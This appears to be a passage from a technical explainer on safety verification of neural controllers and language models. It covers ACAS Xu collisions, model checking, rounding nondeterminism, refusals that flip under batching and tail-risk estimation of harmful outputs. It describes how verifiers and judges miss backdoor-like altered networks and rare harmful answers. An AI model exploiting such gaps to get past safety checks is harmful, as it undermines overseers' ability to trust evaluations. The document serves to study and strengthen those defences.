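Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, had already verified properties of the 45 networks. Each network has 300 neurons that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we know which neurons are active, meaning their input is positive, the network is a linear function and standard methods can decide whether a property holds. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex avoids trying them all by letting its candidate solution temporarily violate the input-output rule at some neurons, then repairing those neurons one at a time. It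 considers the active and inactive cases separately only for neurons it has repaired repeatedly.

The table shows how many networks passed each check.

| Property | Held | Counterexample | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" has a score below a fixed limit (low scores are best) | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
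| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Six further properties, each for one network | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The property in the first row took about four and a half days of computing in total. The 35 counterexamples in the second row turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat the previous advisory. The remaining counterexample was a real discrepancy with the original table, which the developers planned to remove by retraining. (Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle invalidate its results.)

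None of these properties is about collisions. Suppose an intruder approaches head-on and a network alternates between "strong left" and "strong right" every second. It never advises "clear of conflict", so it satisfies the properties in the third row. But the aircraft's heading never changes by more than 3 degrees, so the aircraft keeps flying towards the intruder. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the advisories avoids collisions.

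### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the networks keep aircraft apart. They made the task as easy as they reasonably could:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The other aircraft, which the networks control, also keeps a constant speed.
- The sensors are exact.
- The aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately.

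Every state in this model has exactly one successor, as on the original strip. Bak and Tran argued that a real system should at least be safe under these conditions, though it also has to cope with worse ones. They defined a collision as any approach to within 500 feet (about 150 metres) with no vertical separation.

Like the marking procedure for shields, their search runs backwards from the harm, but it follows the actions of one fixed policy:

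1. Divide all possible collisions into small boxes by position, speed and heading. Record for each box the last advisory and whether the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other.
2. For each box, compute exactly which states one second earlier lead into it under that advisory.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which the networks would have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, which is beyond the system's operating range. A search that gets this far has found a complete run from a permitted start to a collision.

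Step 3 would be difficult for continuous inputs, so Bak and Tran verified a quantised version of the system, which rounds positions, speeds and headings before they enter the networks. States that round to the same values then receive the same advisory, and the program has to run the network only once for them. It doesn't have to analyse individual neurons, so the method works for networks of any size.

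The first attempt divided the collision states into 1,267,200 boxes. The search usually found a collision in the quantised system within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed these runs with the original networks and exact inputs, the aircraft still collided.

In one run, a fast intruder comes into range and the system immediately advises a turn, but the slow aircraft can't get out of the way in time. A longer range might solve this. In a more worrying run, the intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving out of its path. The system turns the aircraft back into the intruder's path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system. In a third run, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision. The intruder's direction is then passing the point where its numerical value jumps from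 −180 to 180 degrees, which Bak and Tran consider a likely cause of the switch.

They then looked for conditions in which they could prove safety. The system has to work for aircraft flying at 100 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof succeeded for speeds between 1,000 and 1,200, after 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. This range is close to the speed of sound and covers less than a fifth of the required one. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the quantised system was unsafe, and a finer search found a collision with the original networks at 964.1. The guarantee applies only to the quantised version, so an engineer who wanted to use it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft's software.

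The method also proved safety in 61 seconds for one fixed pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. An earlier method took 227 hours of processor time to verify a simpler system at the same speeds. The earlier method can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay, which shows that closed-loop proofs can include some disturbances. But a proof at one pair of speeds does not establish safety at others.

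Random testing would have been a poor substitute for the search. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 for aircraft whose altitude difference was shrinking. Batches averaged 17.07 collisions in the first case and 0.07 in the second, so a single batch of the second type would have about a 93 per cent chance of containing no collisions. The simulations also missed some types of collision. At the same altitude, they produced none in which the aircraft flew faster than 452.3 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 881.6.

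The single-decision properties remain true despite these collisions, and would still hold if the wind or the intruder's movements were random, because their proofs don't depend on the environment. But the properties cover only individual decisions, so proving them never established that the aircraft would avoid each other. The safety argument therefore failed even in a deterministic model with perfect sensors.

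Single-decision checks can support a guarantee for whole runs if someone first proves a suitable rule, as the induction did for the strip. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies this approach to a related system that advises aircraft to climb or descend. Earlier researchers had proved that a set of permitted advisories avoids collisions, and the paper checks whether the network stays within such limits. In one unsafe case it found, the network advised descending at 1,500 feet per minute or more directly after advising a climb at that rate. A network that passes this check has a guarantee with no time limit, as long as the aircraft behave as the proof assumes.

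### Computing the risk of a whole run

If the environment is random, a yes-or-no answer about collisions may be less useful than a probability. For a finite MDP, a model checker can compute it. Once the policy is fixed, the agent has no choices left, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which every state has a single probability distribution over next states. COOL-MC, a software tool that connects learned policies with the model checker Storm, builds this chain in four steps:

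1. Run the network in the starting state to find out which action it chooses.
2. Look up that action's possible next states and their probabilities in the MDP, and add them to the chain.
3. Repeat this for every new state until no more appear.
4. Compute the probability that a run of the chain reaches an unsafe state, either within a fixed number of steps or at any time.

Storm calculates this probability from the whole chain, so the result includes rare runs that a simulation would probably miss. The network can again be of any size, because the tool only has to run it. The same chain can also be used to check other properties of a policy. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) gives the example of a game in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives. The probability of picking all the cherries in time is 0.77 under the policy that is best at winning and 0.91 under a policy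 designed to pick the cherries in time.

In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied the tool to a network that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets keep for only about five days, so ordering too many wastes them, while ordering too few can endanger patients. The model is based on a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. Its state contains the day of the week, the stock of platelets of each age and the pending order. Demand varies randomly around an average for each weekday.

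The full MDP has 1,684,220 states, but the network's orders can lead to only 5,209 of them. Within 200 steps, or 100 days, the stock runs out with probability 2.9 per cent and reaches the storage limit with probability 1.1 per cent. The risk of running out rises by about 11 per cent on average for every 25 further steps, which is close to what a constant daily risk would produce.

Here the full MDP was small enough to solve, so Gross could compare the network with the best possible policy. The lowest achievable risk of running out of stock is about 3 in 10 billion, roughly 90 million times lower than the network's, though a policy that aims only to avoid shortages may waste more platelets. No policy can reduce the risk to zero, because the stock never exceeds 30 units, the bank can't order at weekends, and demand in the model can reach 20 units on any day. Over an infinite horizon the stock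 therefore runs out almost surely, just as the robot on the slope eventually falls.

The 2.9 per cent also leaves out some shortages. In the model, a day's demand and the delivery that follows it happen in a single step. If demand exceeds the stock on a Wednesday but platelets arrive on Thursday morning, the model never records an empty stock. The calculation is exact for the property Gross specified, but a hospital would also want to know how often patients don't get the platelets they need.

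A separate query showed that in about half of the runs that end with the blood bank's stock empty, the stock never falls below five units first. A manager who waited for that warning before stepping in would therefore be too late in about half of these runs.

Accuracy on single decisions may be a poor guide to behaviour over whole runs, as another study shows. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had large language models write the weights of small policy networks directly, without training. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs and never carry a passenger while it had less than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1. The language model then edited it to correct individual decisions, which raised the share of states in which it chose an optimal action from 37.9 to 98.4 per cent. The edited network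 met the requirement with probability 0. Evidently, most of the earlier mistakes had been in states that the taxi never reached or where they did no harm, while the few that remained were in states where they caused it to fail. After the model checker Storm reported the failure, the language model repaired the network in one round.

### Unknown models, continuous states and memory

These calculations require an MDP with known probabilities. The platelet demand figures come from one region, and demand at another hospital may differ. The model also cuts off demand at 20 units a day, which slightly distorts the probability of unusually high demand, the kind most likely to empty the stock.

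The states and actions must also be finite. For continuous states, *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) cites earlier methods that divide the space into regions and compute bounds on the probabilities of moving between them. These methods have to analyse the network itself and scale poorly to large networks. The supermartingale certificates described earlier are another option.

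An engineer who has a simulator but no finite model can test a policy by simulation instead. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) searches for a policy and tests it on random scenarios. If a test finds a violation, the program uses that scenario to improve the policy. If the tests find none, it certifies, with a chosen confidence, that the probability of a violation is below a chosen limit. For 95 per cent confidence and a limit of 1 per cent, 299 clean runs are enough. Curcio and colleagues write that their policy for a simulated humanoid robot "never falls regardless of its initial state", but the certificate allows a small probability of falling and holds only for scenarios drawn in the same way as the test scenarios.

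Most of these tools also assume that the network has no memory, but an agent that can't see the whole state often needs memory. A recurrent network stores its memory as a list of numbers called a hidden state, and its next action depends on both the hidden state and the current observation. The checker would therefore have to include the hidden state in each state of the Markov chain. Like beliefs in a POMDP, hidden states may never repeat exactly, so the chain can grow without end.

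To check a recurrent network, researchers can group similar hidden states or compute bounds on them. According to Marzari and colleagues, such bounds may include hidden states that no real run could produce, which causes false alarms. The number of groups can also grow exponentially with the size of the hidden state. The survey lists recurrent networks as an open problem, along with transformers, which use a history of variable length.

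### The most likely action and a sampled one

Many reinforcement learning algorithms produce a policy that assigns each action a probability. The agent can choose its action at random according to these probabilities or always take the most likely one. The result of a safety check for one way of choosing actions can be wrong for the other.

Suppose a network on the deterministic strip gives "stay" a probability of 0.98 in cell 1 and "left" a probability of 0.02. If the robot always takes the most likely action, a verifier that checks only that action correctly reports that the robot never falls. If the robot samples its actions instead, the probability that it falls within 100 decisions in cell 1 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, even though its wheels never slip and its sensor is perfect.

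The original version of COOL-MC checked random policies by always taking the most likely action. Gross and Spieker extended it to include every action with a probability above zero. To find the probability of moving from one state to another, the program multiplies the probability of each action by the probability that the action leads there, then adds up the products. If a policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to state B with probability 0.2, this action adds 0.06 to the probability of moving to B.

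The comparison of the two methods used trained networks for simplified versions of two video games and a task with moving obstacles. The table gives each probability and the number of states in the Markov chain.

| Task | Event | Most likely action | Sampled action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Crossing the road safely | 0.7; 123 states | 0.7; 496 states |
| Avoidance | Collision in under 100 steps | 0.84; 625 states | 0.84; 15,625 states |
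| Crazy Climber | Collision at any time | 0.0; 8,192 states | 1.0; 40,960 states |

In Crazy Climber, the player climbs a wall and has to avoid falling objects. The same network never collides if it always takes its most likely action, but is certain to collide eventually if it samples its actions. The query had no time limit, so even a tiny risk at each step could have produced this result. A calculation over a fixed number of steps would show how serious the risk is in a game of normal length. In the other two tasks, the way actions were chosen made no visible difference, so the effect depends on the policy and the environment.

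Checking the sampled policy also took longer, with the time for Avoidance rising from 1.5 seconds to 1,325 seconds. In all three tasks, the chain for sampled actions contained as many states as the full MDP. COOL-MC therefore lost the advantage it had in the platelet study, where it needed less than 1 per cent of the states. This is likely whenever a network gives every action some probability. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) reports the same for policies computed by quantum circuits, where measurement makes the choice of action random.

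That study also added simulated hardware noise to the circuits and recalculated the probability of reaching a goal. Most types of noise reduced that probability, but extra randomness in a policy can also help. In a small skiing task, a low level of one type of noise raised the probability to 27 per cent above that of a conventional network.

A designer can avoid the mismatch by deploying the version that was checked, but taking the most likely action is not always safer than sampling. If a network gives "left" a probability of 0.4 in cell 1 and the other two actions 0.3 each, a robot that takes the most likely action falls on its first decision there, while one that samples survives that decision with probability 0.6.

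If the robot has to sample its actions, a shield can block "left" in cell 1 before the draw, which restores the original guarantee on the deterministic strip. Without a shield, a single-decision check can still limit the risk if it tests how far the network's score for "left" is below its highest score. Networks usually convert these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If the score for "left" in cell 1 is at least 9.22 below the highest score, the probability of "left" is below 0.0001, and the risk over 100 decisions in that cell is below 1 per cent. A step-wise verifier can check this margin just as it checks which action has the highest score. But softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so a robot that keeps making decisions in cell 1 will almost surely fall eventually.

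## Rounding, execution order and sampled outputs

Most verifiers analyse a neural network as a function of real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds after almost every operation. On the strip, ten additions of 0.1 gave a sum just below 1, which disabled the robot's safety rule. A proof about the real-number network may likewise not apply to the deployed one, whose output can also change between runs on the same input.

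### Why the order of additions matters

A double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits, so 2⁵³ + 1 doesn't fit and the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. Evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right therefore gives 0. Subtracting first gives 1, the correct answer. The order makes no difference for real numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic doesn't need to specify it.

The differences are usually far smaller. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a program that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is 0, but the program returned 102 different answers, all within 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of 0.

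Neural networks consist largely of long sums, which graphics processors (GPUs) divide among many cores. If the cores added their results to a shared total as they finished, the order would depend on chance timing. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the programs that run language models rarely work this way, although many people blame chance ordering for the models' varying answers. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

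The order of addition changes because servers process several users' requests together, in a batch. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the parts. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. The server always gives the same outputs for the same batch, but users can't control the batch, so someone who sends the same request twice may get two different answers.

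### Verified networks that fail when deployed

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity distinguish two kinds of soundness in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). A verifier is theoretically sound if every property it confirms is true of the exact network. It is practically sound if every property it confirms is true of every output the deployed network could produce, in any order of operations that the hardware and software allow.

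Many theoretically sound verifiers use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and rounds the bounds outwards. The bounds always contain the exact result, but they can miss a rounded one. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 4, 4, 2, 1,000 and −1,000. In that order, the running totals are 8, 10, 1,010 and 10. None of them needs rounding, so interval arithmetic returns the single value 10. But if the computer starts with 1,000 and adds −1,000 last, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, loses the other 4 and the 2 in the same way, and ends with 0.

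Szász and colleagues prove that if a computer may add numbers in any order, there are always inputs and an order for which the verifier's interval misses a possible output. The lower bound is reliable if the verifier follows the order that gives the lowest result. In the example, starting with 1,000 gives an interval from 0 to 30, which covers both answers. But no simple rule, such as adding the largest numbers first, always finds that order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is computationally intractable.

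To test existing verifiers, researchers altered a network that recognises handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the computer running it. One version classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another scored 0.11 per cent on a GPU when it processed images one at a time and 98.11 per cent when it processed them in batches of ten. The researchers tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on four altered networks. Every configuration missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the four networks, so none was practically sound.

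This result is about deliberately altered networks, so it matters to anyone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier, but it doesn't show that rounding often invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. One of the two networks that every verifier missed didn't misbehave in any of the eight environments tested, although at least one permitted order of operations would have made it do so.

Ordinary networks are also vulnerable. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) left the networks unchanged and adjusted the brightness of images until a verifier could only just confirm that small changes would not change the predicted class. They then found small changes that made the deployed network choose a different class. They concluded that verifiers must model the deployed network's arithmetic, but the tests five years later show that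 the main tools still did not.

A textbook bound on rounding error shows why these cases need either a special network or an input close to the boundary. When a computer adds n numbers in double precision, in any order, the error is at most about n × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ times the sum of their absolute values. For a thousand numbers of size 1, that is about 10⁻¹⁰. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, it is about 6, which is useless when the correct answer is 1. If a verifier proves that the right class leads by more than the largest possible total rounding error, the order of addition can't change the decision.

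Engineers can also remove the uncertainty about execution order. If the deployed network always uses one known order, precision and rounding rule, interval arithmetic that follows the same steps is practically sound. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed unit, so additions are exact in any order unless a total grows too large for the format. Multiplications still need rounding, but the error has a known limit. Tools such as COOL-MC run the network instead of analysing it, so their results already include the computer's rounding and carry over to any machine that computes in the same way.

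### Language models at temperature zero

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. At temperature zero, a setting often called deterministic, the software always picks the token with the highest score. But if the two best scores are nearly equal, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and every later token then depends on the new choice.

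Thinking Machines Lab asked a model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

The rate of such changes depends strongly on the number format. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same text both by itself and in a batch of 32, and compared the model's preferred token at 32,640 steps. The preferred token changed at 320 steps, or about 1 per cent, in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits. It changed at 45 steps in a 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits, and at none in 32-bit arithmetic.

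If each token had a 1 per cent chance of changing, independently of the others, a 100-token answer would have about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one change. On a set of school maths problems, 53.8 per cent of the answers from Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's unmodified model differed between the two batch sizes. Training the model to put its most likely token further ahead of the others reduced this to 38.1 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

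Their measurements also show that an engineer who tested only texts of 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that batching has no effect. At that length, the scores were identical at every batch size tested. For texts of 384 tokens, the scores were identical in batches of 32, but about half the steps showed a difference in batches of 8 or 16.

Small numerical differences can also change a model's benchmark score. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In bfloat16, the scores of one reasoning model, which writes out long chains of steps before it answers, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a mathematics competition. In 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero.

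Higher precision makes changes rarer but does not rule them out. Even with no changes in 32,640 steps, the true rate could be as high as about one in 11,000 at 95 per cent confidence, if the steps were independent. Yuan and colleagues allowed their reasoning models up to 32,768 tokens per answer, so a change could still occur within a single answer. To remove the effect of batching, the software must add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models.

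### Refusals that change

These variations matter for safety if they can turn a refusal into compliance. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, compared the answers of three small models at temperature zero under different batch conditions. An automatic scorer marked 0.51 per cent of the safety results as changed. Kadadekar read 63 of the suspected cases and found only 17 real changes in behaviour. Most of the rest were refusals in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16 per cent.

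Across 15 models, the rate ranged from 0 to 2.39 per cent. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered changes in the other direction by 159 to 81, so batching did not consistently make models less safe. In a further test of 55 suspected cases, 22 changed again with standard software, but none changed with software that fixes the order of additions.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports much higher figures. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models, five times each at temperature zero, and had another language model, the judge, label each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 5 to 12 per cent of the requests. Five runs and three labels leave more room for changes than Kadadekar's comparison, and some changes come from the judge's inconsistency, including at least 9 of the 81 for one model. Without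 a manual check like Kadadekar's, the share of real changes remains uncertain.

### Sampling on purpose

Most chat services use a temperature above zero, so they draw each token at random, with probabilities that the softmax function computes from the scores. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. In Larsen's tests at temperature one, the label changed for 13 to 24 per cent of the requests.

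*The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates this randomness from the effects of batching. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, produces the same draws on every run. But the scores can still vary with the batch, so full reproducibility also requires a fixed order of additions. Reproducibility doesn't make an answer safe, since a harmful answer would also repeat on every run.

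Softmax gives every token some probability, so every possible answer has some probability, including every harmful one. Many systems exclude the least likely tokens. Yuan and colleagues, for example, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the probability. This removes some answers entirely, but the cut-off depends only on how likely each token is, and after a harmful opening sentence, a harmful continuation may be the most likely one.

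In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful output a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without trying to get around the safeguards. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer at temperature zero | 10,000 answers at temperature one |
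|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures depend on a learned judge, which makes mistakes. If it wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63 per cent of requests would appear to fail after 10,000 answers even if every answer were harmless. The second column is therefore less reliable than the first. However, a judge with that error rate for every model couldn't have produced the low figures for Phi-4 and Olmo.

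### What a clean test can rule out

Even a tiny failure rate adds up over many answers, as it did over the robot's steps. Angell and colleagues consider a model that receives a million requests a day and fails once in a million, which averages one harmful answer a day. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent on a given day and 99.9 per cent over a week.

If a developer samples one answer to each of 1,000 prompts and finds no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, the same bound as after the robot's 1,000 clean trials. That would mean 3,000 harmful answers per million. To show with the same confidence that the risk of any failure in a million answers is at most 1 per cent, the developer would need about 298 million answers without a failure.

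The developer also has to draw the test prompts from the same distribution as users' prompts. A thousand answers to one prompt don't measure the risk on other prompts, and Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, a test that finds none supports an upper bound on the probability of harm that is twice as high as it would be with a perfect judge.

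### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, estimate the probability that each test prompt produces a given behaviour, rather than only checking whether one answer fails. They can measure probabilities far below 1 per cent, for example by using the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of a particular harmful answer. They then examine how the highest probability for any prompt grows with the number of prompts.

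If each probability is written as 10⁻ᵏ, the method assumes that k for the most dangerous prompt in a set shrinks by a constant factor whenever the set becomes ten times larger. For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the factor is 4/6, or 2/3. The forecast is then about 10⁻²·⁷ for 10,000 prompts and about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7 per cent, for 100,000. In practice, the method fits the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

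Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. Across all their tests of the worst prompt, some of which started from only 100 prompts, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. About a third of all these forecasts were too low.

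This helps in deciding where to look for problems, but it isn't a guarantee. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reason to expect such a trend, but a few test prompts may not reveal the true tail. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than a thousandfold increase. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, whereas an attacker would change tactics after each failure.

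Angell and colleagues estimate the risk of a single prompt with fewer samples than ordinary testing needs. They modify the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely in the modified model as in the original, it counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, while ordinary testing needs 10 to 20 times as many. The correction is exact on average only if the modified model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. If it rarely produces some of them, a small sample will probably miss them and the estimate will be too low.

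A third approach divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose one prompt in ten produces an unusually long answer, one in ten of those produces an even longer one, and so on. Six such stages lead to an event with a probability of one in a million, but each stage only requires estimating a probability of one in ten. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, in some cases with as few as 200 test prompts.

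Eshra and colleagues' program requires a precisely defined source of prompts, so it generates them from random numbers and the vocabulary of another language model. The results vary with the choice of that other model, so they use the probabilities to compare models under the same conditions, not to estimate how often the behaviour will occur in use.

The hardest cases are those where ordinary testing cannot check the estimate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods on small models where the events had known probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some methods often returned exactly zero because they found no input that triggered the event. Another tended to overestimate the probability of the rarest events, which is the less dangerous mistake if the aim is to avoid missing a catastrophic failure.

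### A claim of almost-sure safety

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues make a much stronger claim in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025). Their method, InferenceGuard, leaves the model unchanged and steers its choice of tokens. They write that it produces safe answers "almost surely, i.e., with a probability approaching one", but "almost surely" means with a probability of exactly one.

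They treat writing an answer as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition is deterministic because it only adds that token to the text. Every answer starts with a safety budget of 10 points, unlike a shield's violation budget, which is a probability. Each token uses up some of the budget according to a harm score, and an answer that uses it all up receives an infinite penalty.

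The theorem follows almost directly from this penalty. A policy with any positive probability of using up the budget would have an infinite average penalty, so if the best policy's average penalty is finite, it stays within the budget with probability one. Because answers have a maximum length and the vocabulary is finite, no answer the policy can produce would then exceed the budget. The probability covers only the random choice of tokens under that policy, not the range of prompts or the chance that the harm score is wrong.

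The theorem assumes that such a policy exists and doesn't show that InferenceGuard finds it. The program replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one, samples a limited number of continuations and keeps the best. When it can't score unfinished answers, it uses a small neural network to predict whether they will stay within the budget. In the experiments, 91.04 per cent of answers from a model without safety training stayed within the budget, as did 100 per cent of answers from a model that already had it. The first result is far from almost-sure safety. For the second model, even 3,400 answers without a failure, the size of the full test set, would show only that the failure rate is below about 0.09 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

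Both percentages also depend on a neural network that Dai and colleagues published in 2023. Ji and colleagues use its harm score both to deduct from the budget and to decide whether the finished answer is safe, so the network's errors don't appear in the results. The search may even favour these errors, because it picks the best of many continuations and is more likely to pick a harmful one if the network scores its harm too low. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) to future work.

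A simpler program could keep the harm score below 10 by scoring each finished answer and sending a fixed refusal instead if the score was 10 or more. As long as the refusal itself scored below 10, this guarantee would hold whatever the prompt, the random draws or the order of additions. The model would be less helpful than with InferenceGuard, which tries to find a better answer. Neither this program nor a policy that satisfied the theorem would stop a harmful answer that the judge scored at 9.
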